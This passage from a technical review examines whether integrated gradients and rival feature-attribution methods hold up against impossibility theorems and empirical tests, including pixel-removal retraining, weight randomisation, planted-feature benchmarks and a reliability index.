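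Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative even for nearly linear models once the class of models allows small, steep wiggles around a straight line. Gradients become informative again if their size and the model's curvature are limited, or if the developer vouches for the explanation throughout a neighbourhood of the input. These results are not specific to integrated gradients, but they weaken the case for simply replacing it with the gradient.

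*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and contrasts this impossibility result with the one by Bilodeau and colleagues. It proposes attributions to groups of features instead. It also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but this overlooks their proposal to query the model.

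A defender can also reply that integrated gradients only explains the difference from the baseline. For 3x − 2x², the attribution of 1 equals the amount the output would fall if the feature went back to 0. The theorem does not contradict this, since it requires the baseline to lie outside the interval in question.

With several features, however, a feature's attribution need not equal even the change in output from returning that feature to its baseline. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5, but returning either one to 0 lowers the output by 1. The defence also doesn't help the loan applicant, who wants to know the effect of one change.

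### Attribution without completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with simple functions that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Once they define attributions for these functions, linearity extends the method to sums of them, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

For two features between 0 and 1, take a box that extends from a to b in x₁ and from c to d in x₂. In their introductory example, x₁ gets d − c if its value lies between a and b, and zero otherwise, while x₂ gets b − a under the corresponding condition. If the box is long in x₂, almost any value of x₂ will do, so most of the credit goes to x₁. Adding up ever smaller boxes gives

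$$A_1(x) = \int_0^1 F(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad A_2(x) = \int_0^1 F(y, x_2)\,dy .$$

Each feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other one varies. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 0.5), the attributions are 0.5 and 0.25. They add up to 0.75, but the output is 0.5, so completeness fails.

A method that gives up completeness can still fail to show how the model would behave if the feature changed. With a single feature, this construction gives F(x), the prediction, so the four functions at the start of this section would again get scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.

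But the framework does allow attributions that show how the model's output would change if a feature changed. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a classical theorem to show that a linear attribution is a weighted total of the model's outputs, provided that small changes to the outputs everywhere change the attribution only slightly. The weights may depend on the input but not on the model. One attribution of this form is F(x + h) − F(x), where h raises a single feature by a chosen amount. It directly measures the effect the loan applicant asks about, and calculating it takes two runs of the model.

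Integrated gradients does not meet the continuity condition. In the earlier stability example, a sine ripple barely changed the output but gave one feature all the credit, and a finer ripple can do the same while changing the output even less. Because integrated gradients fails this condition, it is also not covered by another theorem in the paper, which bounds how far methods that satisfy the axioms can differ from the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The bound on the average slope above still applies to integrated gradients.

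### Correlated features and equally good models

People often treat an attribution from one model as evidence about the world, for example by reporting that income is the main cause of default. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) addresses an obstacle to this inference, which is that equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders.

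Suppose x₁ and x₂ are almost identical in the data. The models 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ then make almost the same predictions. At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), their attributions are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Each pair matches how its own model responds to changes in the features. For example, raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.15 to the first model's output and 0.05 to the second's. The two pairs rank the features in opposite orders, so no single ranking is correct for both models.

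Caraker and colleagues state this as a conflict between three properties of a ranking. A ranking is *faithful* if it follows the attributions of the model it describes, *stable* if it stays the same for all the models under consideration, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. This kind of completeness is unrelated to attributions adding up. If the attributions of two models order a pair of features differently, no ranking can have all three properties.

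That proof takes four lines. The more substantial claim is that ordinary training produces such disagreements. If two features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure, either is equally likely to rank higher, so two training runs will disagree about their order half the time. Caraker and colleagues, mostly using SHAP, report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", which is wrong because integrated gradients satisfies both.

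A model can also give weight to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome because that feature is correlated with another one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that integrated gradients, among other methods, gives nonzero attributions to such features, called suppressors. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise from a sensor and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, the attributions with baseline (0, 0) are 5 and −2. The attribution to x₂ is correct because the model uses x₂, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that x₂ is related to the signal.

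When rankings are unstable, Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging their attributions and accepting ties. They report that using 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. For the two models above, the average is (1, 1), which fairly summarizes what the data support. But a bank that uses 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ to decide applications should not give an applicant that average, because raising x₁ helps three times as much as raising x₂ in that model.

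## Do methods that satisfy the axioms do better in tests?

The axioms are stated for every function, but a user applies an attribution method to one trained network. If the axioms capture what makes an attribution good, methods that satisfy them should do better on trained networks than methods that don't. Researchers have tested attribution methods by removing the top-ranked features and retraining the network, by randomising the network's weights, and by inserting features of known importance.

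### Removing features and retraining

Deletion tests run a network on altered images unlike those it was trained on. To avoid this, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained a network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels lack, so lower accuracy means a better ranking.

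They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, five times for each setting on ImageNet, Food101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They ran integrated gradients with a black baseline and 25 steps. As controls, they ranked pixels without using the network, once at random and once with a Sobel filter, which detects edges. The table shows the accuracy after they replaced 90% of the pixels.

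| Ranking | ImageNet | Food101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Gradient, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.41% | 27.81% | 14.93% |

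In tests that retrained the model after replacing pixels, integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient on all three datasets, and both did worse than a random ranking. The order was the same whether 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the pixels were replaced. Without retraining, replacing 90% of the pixels at random cut ImageNet accuracy to 0.5%, so every ranking appeared to work.

Integrated gradients may have done worse than chance because the ranking used signed attributions. It puts the most positive attributions first, so the last 10% of pixels to remain are those with the most negative attributions, and the network may depend on them just as strongly. Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂ and ignores eight other features. If every feature is 1 and the baseline is zero, the attributions are 1 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and 0 for the rest. Removing the nine top-ranked features leaves x₂, which is informative,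 while removing nine at random leaves an informative feature only one time in five.

When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which removes the signs, integrated gradients did slightly better than random. The signs therefore explain why it had done worse than random, but not why its advantage without them was so small. Averaging the squares over 15 noisy copies of each image helped far more. These averages don't add up to the change in output, so the best rankings in the benchmark came from attributions that violate completeness.

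The test's main weakness is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network whose predictions the method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that retraining therefore measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. This can penalise a correct attribution. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the original network uses only x₁. The dummy axiom requires x₂ to get zero attribution, but removing x₁ does not reduce the retrained network's accuracy, because it can learn from x₂. If a method wrongly splits the credit between them, the test removes both copies early and the method scores better. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that select a few features, but consider the test valid for deep networks, where all features can contribute. Neighbouring pixels are often near-copies, though, and a deep network need not use them equally.

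The pattern of replaced pixels can also reveal the label. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a dog, replacing them leaves a dog-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise, whereas replacing pixels at random leaves no such shape.

Two smaller studies on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, also found that integrated gradients did poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest did not lower accuracy until 70% of all pixels were gone. GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the activity of a late layer, did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a similar gap and notes that integrated gradients performs badly despite its axioms. But when the 2021 paper smoothed the heatmaps of its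 own method, that method scored about as well as GradCAM. Some of GradCAM's advantage may therefore come from smoothness, because a network can guess missing pixels from their neighbours unless whole patches are removed, as happens with a smooth heatmap.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* and concluded that the explanations before and after the replacement were similar, both visually and quantitatively.

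In defense of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the similarity arose because the analysis ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels that always get zero attribution.

The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns them all zero for any network. Taking absolute values made the other entries non-negative. When the same 80% of entries are zero in two such lists, their rank correlation is about 0.98 even if the other entries are in unrelated order.

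Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits. When they left out the black pixels but kept the absolute values, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It stayed there because every attribution contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which does not depend on the network. Multiplying the same digits by pairs of random vectors gave almost the same correlation, 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

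The usual pictures hide how attributions change as a network is randomised. Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative attributions separately and found that parts of a figure 8 flipped sign during randomisation. The total attribution also shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when the score for the original label falls, but rescaling each heatmap to the full brightness range hides this. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the attributions are trustworthy, and agreed that visualisation needs more work.

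Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) then expanded the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and reported correlations with and without signs. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. With signs, the correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, and on Inception its curve coincided with the plain gradient's. Yet a bird's outline remained visible in the integrated gradients heatmap after they randomised several blocks of layers, and guided backpropagation's results barely changed.

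"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test of networks trained on shuffled labels until each had memorised over 95% of them. Many integrated gradients attributions had different signs from those for a network trained on the true labels, but the digit in the input image still stood out, and a viewer could mistake the heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

The attributions can be correct even when the outline is visible. In a linear model with random weights, pixel i contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so a bright pixel tends to contribute more than a dark one. (Adebayo and colleagues divide this by 2, which would violate completeness, but the slip does not affect their argument.) The picture is accurate for the random model but is poor evidence that a model has learned anything. Sundararajan and Taly's reply is therefore right about the attribution values, and the test shows a failure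 of visual inspection.

Passing the test proves little, because a method that returns fresh random numbers each time passes it perfectly. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients on Inception fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

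### Planting features with known importance

In a planted-feature test, the experimenter chooses which features matter. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, made three such tasks, each with 20 features and three classes, and trained a network on each. Five or six features determined the class and the rest were noise. In the interaction task, one class had the score x₀x₁ + x₂. The baseline for integrated gradients set each feature to its average.

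Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by its slope at the input, and fails completeness and sensitivity(a). *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that input × gradient is integrated gradients with a single step. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, first filters the gradient to keep the directions that matter most across the training data, and also fails completeness. In the table, each cell gives the rank correlation with the intended answer, then the share of attribution that went to noise features. The last row shows what random scores would get on average.

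| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| Random scores | 0, 75% | 0, 75% | 0, 70% |

Integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along the path, did almost no better than a single gradient on the two nonlinear tasks. Its lead on the linear task was smaller than the variation between runs. SHAP did better than integrated gradients throughout. The version tested, DeepExplainer, builds on DeepLIFT's rules, so it is not guaranteed to satisfy implementation invariance. It also used 200 training examples as its reference, while integrated gradients used a single average, so the choice of baseline may explain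 why SHAP did better.

The intended answer for the nonlinear tasks is open to objection because Katakam computed it as input × gradient on the formula that generated the data. For x₀x₁ + x₂ with x₀ = x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, this gives intended importances of 1, 1 and 0.8, so x₂ ranks last. Integrated gradients on the same formula, with baseline zero, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so x₂ ranks first. The test would therefore count integrated gradients as wrong even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

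The noise shares on the nonlinear tasks have a different problem, because the networks had memorised wrong labels, and noise features help with that. The networks fitted 100% of their training labels, some of which were wrong by design, but only 84% to 85% of the test labels. By the dummy axiom, the 45% and 53% for integrated gradients reflect the network's reliance on noise along the path, rather than a mistake by the method. AGOP-IxG comes closer to the intended answer, but it may do so by filtering out some of that reliance.

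The rank correlations in the linear task are easy to misread because 15 features tie at zero importance. A method that gives them all slightly different scores can't reach a correlation above about 0.76, so 0.71 is close to the maximum for such a method.

Katakam also ran the retraining test on two real tables, one about income and one about credit card default. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, and lower is better. On the income table, integrated gradients scored 0.3940 and input × gradient scored 0.3942. On the credit card table, they scored 0.3813 and 0.3834. On each table, all five methods scored within 0.01 of each other.

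### Image and language models in 2025 and 2026

Some methods that break the axioms do well in recent image benchmarks. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.711 for placing attribution on the object, against 0.481 for the plain gradient. The 2017 paper had rejected this family of methods because it fails implementation invariance, which the gradient satisfies. However, the variant's settings were chosen for localisation, while the gradient has no settings to adjust. A heatmap can also highlight the object when the network relies on something else, as the doctored digits with an informative corner showed.

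*Feature salience* (2026) compares integrated gradients, deconvolution, Gradient SHAP and two versions of relevance propagation with two baselines that use no model, an edge filter and the raw image. It concludes that the salience of a feature, rather than its informativeness for the task, drives explanations. This criticism applies both to methods that satisfy the axioms and to methods that don't.

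*AGOP as Explanation* (2026) warns that integrated gradients can fail when pixels multiply each other, because each pixel's gradient may be small. Small gradients alone don't cause a failure. For the product of ten features, all at 1 with baseline zero, each feature's gradient is $\alpha^9$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, which averages 0.1. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of 0.1, and the ten attributions add up to the entire output. The risk is that unrelated pixels with larger individual attributions rank above the pixels that multiply each other.

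Reports on language models conflict. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to choose the words from which it builds steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. It found integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, both in text models and in models that also take images.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses integrated gradients with a path that starts from a prompt whose embeddings are all zero. Near the start of that path, the inputs are unlike anything in the training data, but the gradients are large, so they dominate the average. Language models also tend to attend to the earliest tokens regardless of their meaning. In the paper's example, integrated gradients attributed too much influence to those tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". The failure comes from the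 zero baseline and the straight path from it, both of which the axioms permit.

Removal tests on language models are also hard to compare. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked words in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Several methods were competitive when one short span contained the answer. On film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words, every method except the paper's own did much worse, including integrated gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such results depend on whether the experimenter masks a word or replaces it. DiffID scores for images similarly depended on the baseline.

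None of these four language-model papers tests integrated gradients against an answer known in advance. They provide too little evidence to tell whether it works better or worse than other methods on language.

### A reliability index from February 2026

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure whether an explanation stays the same under ordinary changes. They call the average distance between the explanations before and after a change the drift, Δ, and define the Explanation Reliability Index as

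$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

An index of 1 means no drift. Separate versions of the index cover small input noise, redundant features, model updates, data shifts and successive moments in time.

The index has four axioms of its own. Sengupta and colleagues judge that gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients partly satisfy the one on small perturbations and fail those on redundancy and on shifts in the data or over time. The axioms' formal definitions give a more favourable result.

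The small-perturbation test requires attributions to be Lipschitz continuous near the input. Integrated gradients passes if the network's gradient is Lipschitz continuous, but it can fail for ReLU networks, as in the example of the two thermometers.

The redundancy requirement is that if one feature becomes a copy of another, merging them should not change the explanation. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (1, 1). The definition deletes the copy's entry, so the merged feature should get 1. But completeness requires it to get 2, because it is responsible for the whole output. Every method that satisfies completeness and symmetry preservation therefore fails on this example. An appendix defines the redundancy score differently, by replacing one feature with a near-copy of another and comparing the attributions. If the two features were already equal, integrated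 gradients passes this version wherever its attributions are continuous.

The formal axiom for model updates requires the index to approach 1 as the drift approaches 0, which the formula ensures for every method. The informal version requires a small update to change the explanation only slightly. Integrated gradients satisfies this if the network's slopes change gradually with its weights.

The axiom on shifts in the data requires average attributions to stay close when two populations of inputs are close. This follows from the axiom's own assumption that attributions are Lipschitz continuous everywhere, because each input can be matched with a nearby one from the other population, and their attributions can't differ by much. Integrated gradients therefore satisfies the axiom for smooth networks on a bounded range of inputs, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

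Integrated gradients scored 0.992 for noise, 0.812 for redundancy and 0.987 for model updates on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. The paper reports drift for three other datasets: brain recordings, phone movement data and Norwegian electricity demand.

| Dataset | Noise | Redundancy | Model updates | Time | Time, random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.682 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
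| Phone movement | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.323 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Electricity demand | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.949 | 0.006 |

All columns but the last are for integrated gradients. A drift of 0.997 gives an index of only about 0.50, far below the score on CIFAR-10. But these numbers are probably not all drifts, because the same table lists −0.2885 for SHAP, and a distance can't be negative. If some entries are similarities, a value near 1 would mean the explanation was stable. So we can't tell from the table how reliable integrated gradients is.

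Random attributions drift less over time than integrated gradients on all three datasets. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a method that always returns the same numbers gets a perfect index. They call reliability necessary for a useful explanation, but in their synthetic experiment, input × gradient had an index of only 0.21 over time, while a linear model built on its top-ranked features explained 87% of the variation in the outcome.

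### Do the axioms predict the results?

Comparisons between methods that differ in an axiom give little sign that satisfying it improves test results. The plain gradient fails completeness and sensitivity(a), but it beat integrated gradients in the retraining test and matched it under weight randomisation when signs were kept. It also did better on some of the tables in the eight-dataset experiments, where the correct answers came from the networks themselves. *GrAInS* reports the main result in the other direction.

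Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT violates. Sengupta and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network trained on five variables, three of which tied for last place in the correct ranking. Both methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.894 with the correct one. That is the highest possible score for a method that doesn't reproduce the tie, so both found the right order, and the task was too easy to show a difference between them.

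Guided backpropagation is the best example of a method whose failure on an axiom was a useful warning. It fails sensitivity(a), and its attributions hardly changed when the model's weights were randomised in the original test. But the plain gradient fails the same axiom and its attributions changed a lot, so guided backpropagation's result could not have been predicted from the axiom alone.

Some poor results come from using integrated gradients with a black or all-zero baseline, as people commonly do. Others come from the tests, such as a ranking that discards half the important pixels because of the sign of their scores, or an answer key computed with a competing formula.

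A fairer comparison would give every method the same baseline and use a network whose weights are set by hand, so that the experimenter knows which features it uses. Integrated gradients would give exactly zero to every feature the network ignores, as the dummy axiom already guarantees. For the features the network does use, knowing the weights often doesn't determine how much credit each should get. For example, at the input (1, 0.5), a network that computes x₁x₂ behaves the same way whether a method reports (0.25, 0.25) or (0.4, 0.1), so running the network can't show which division is right.
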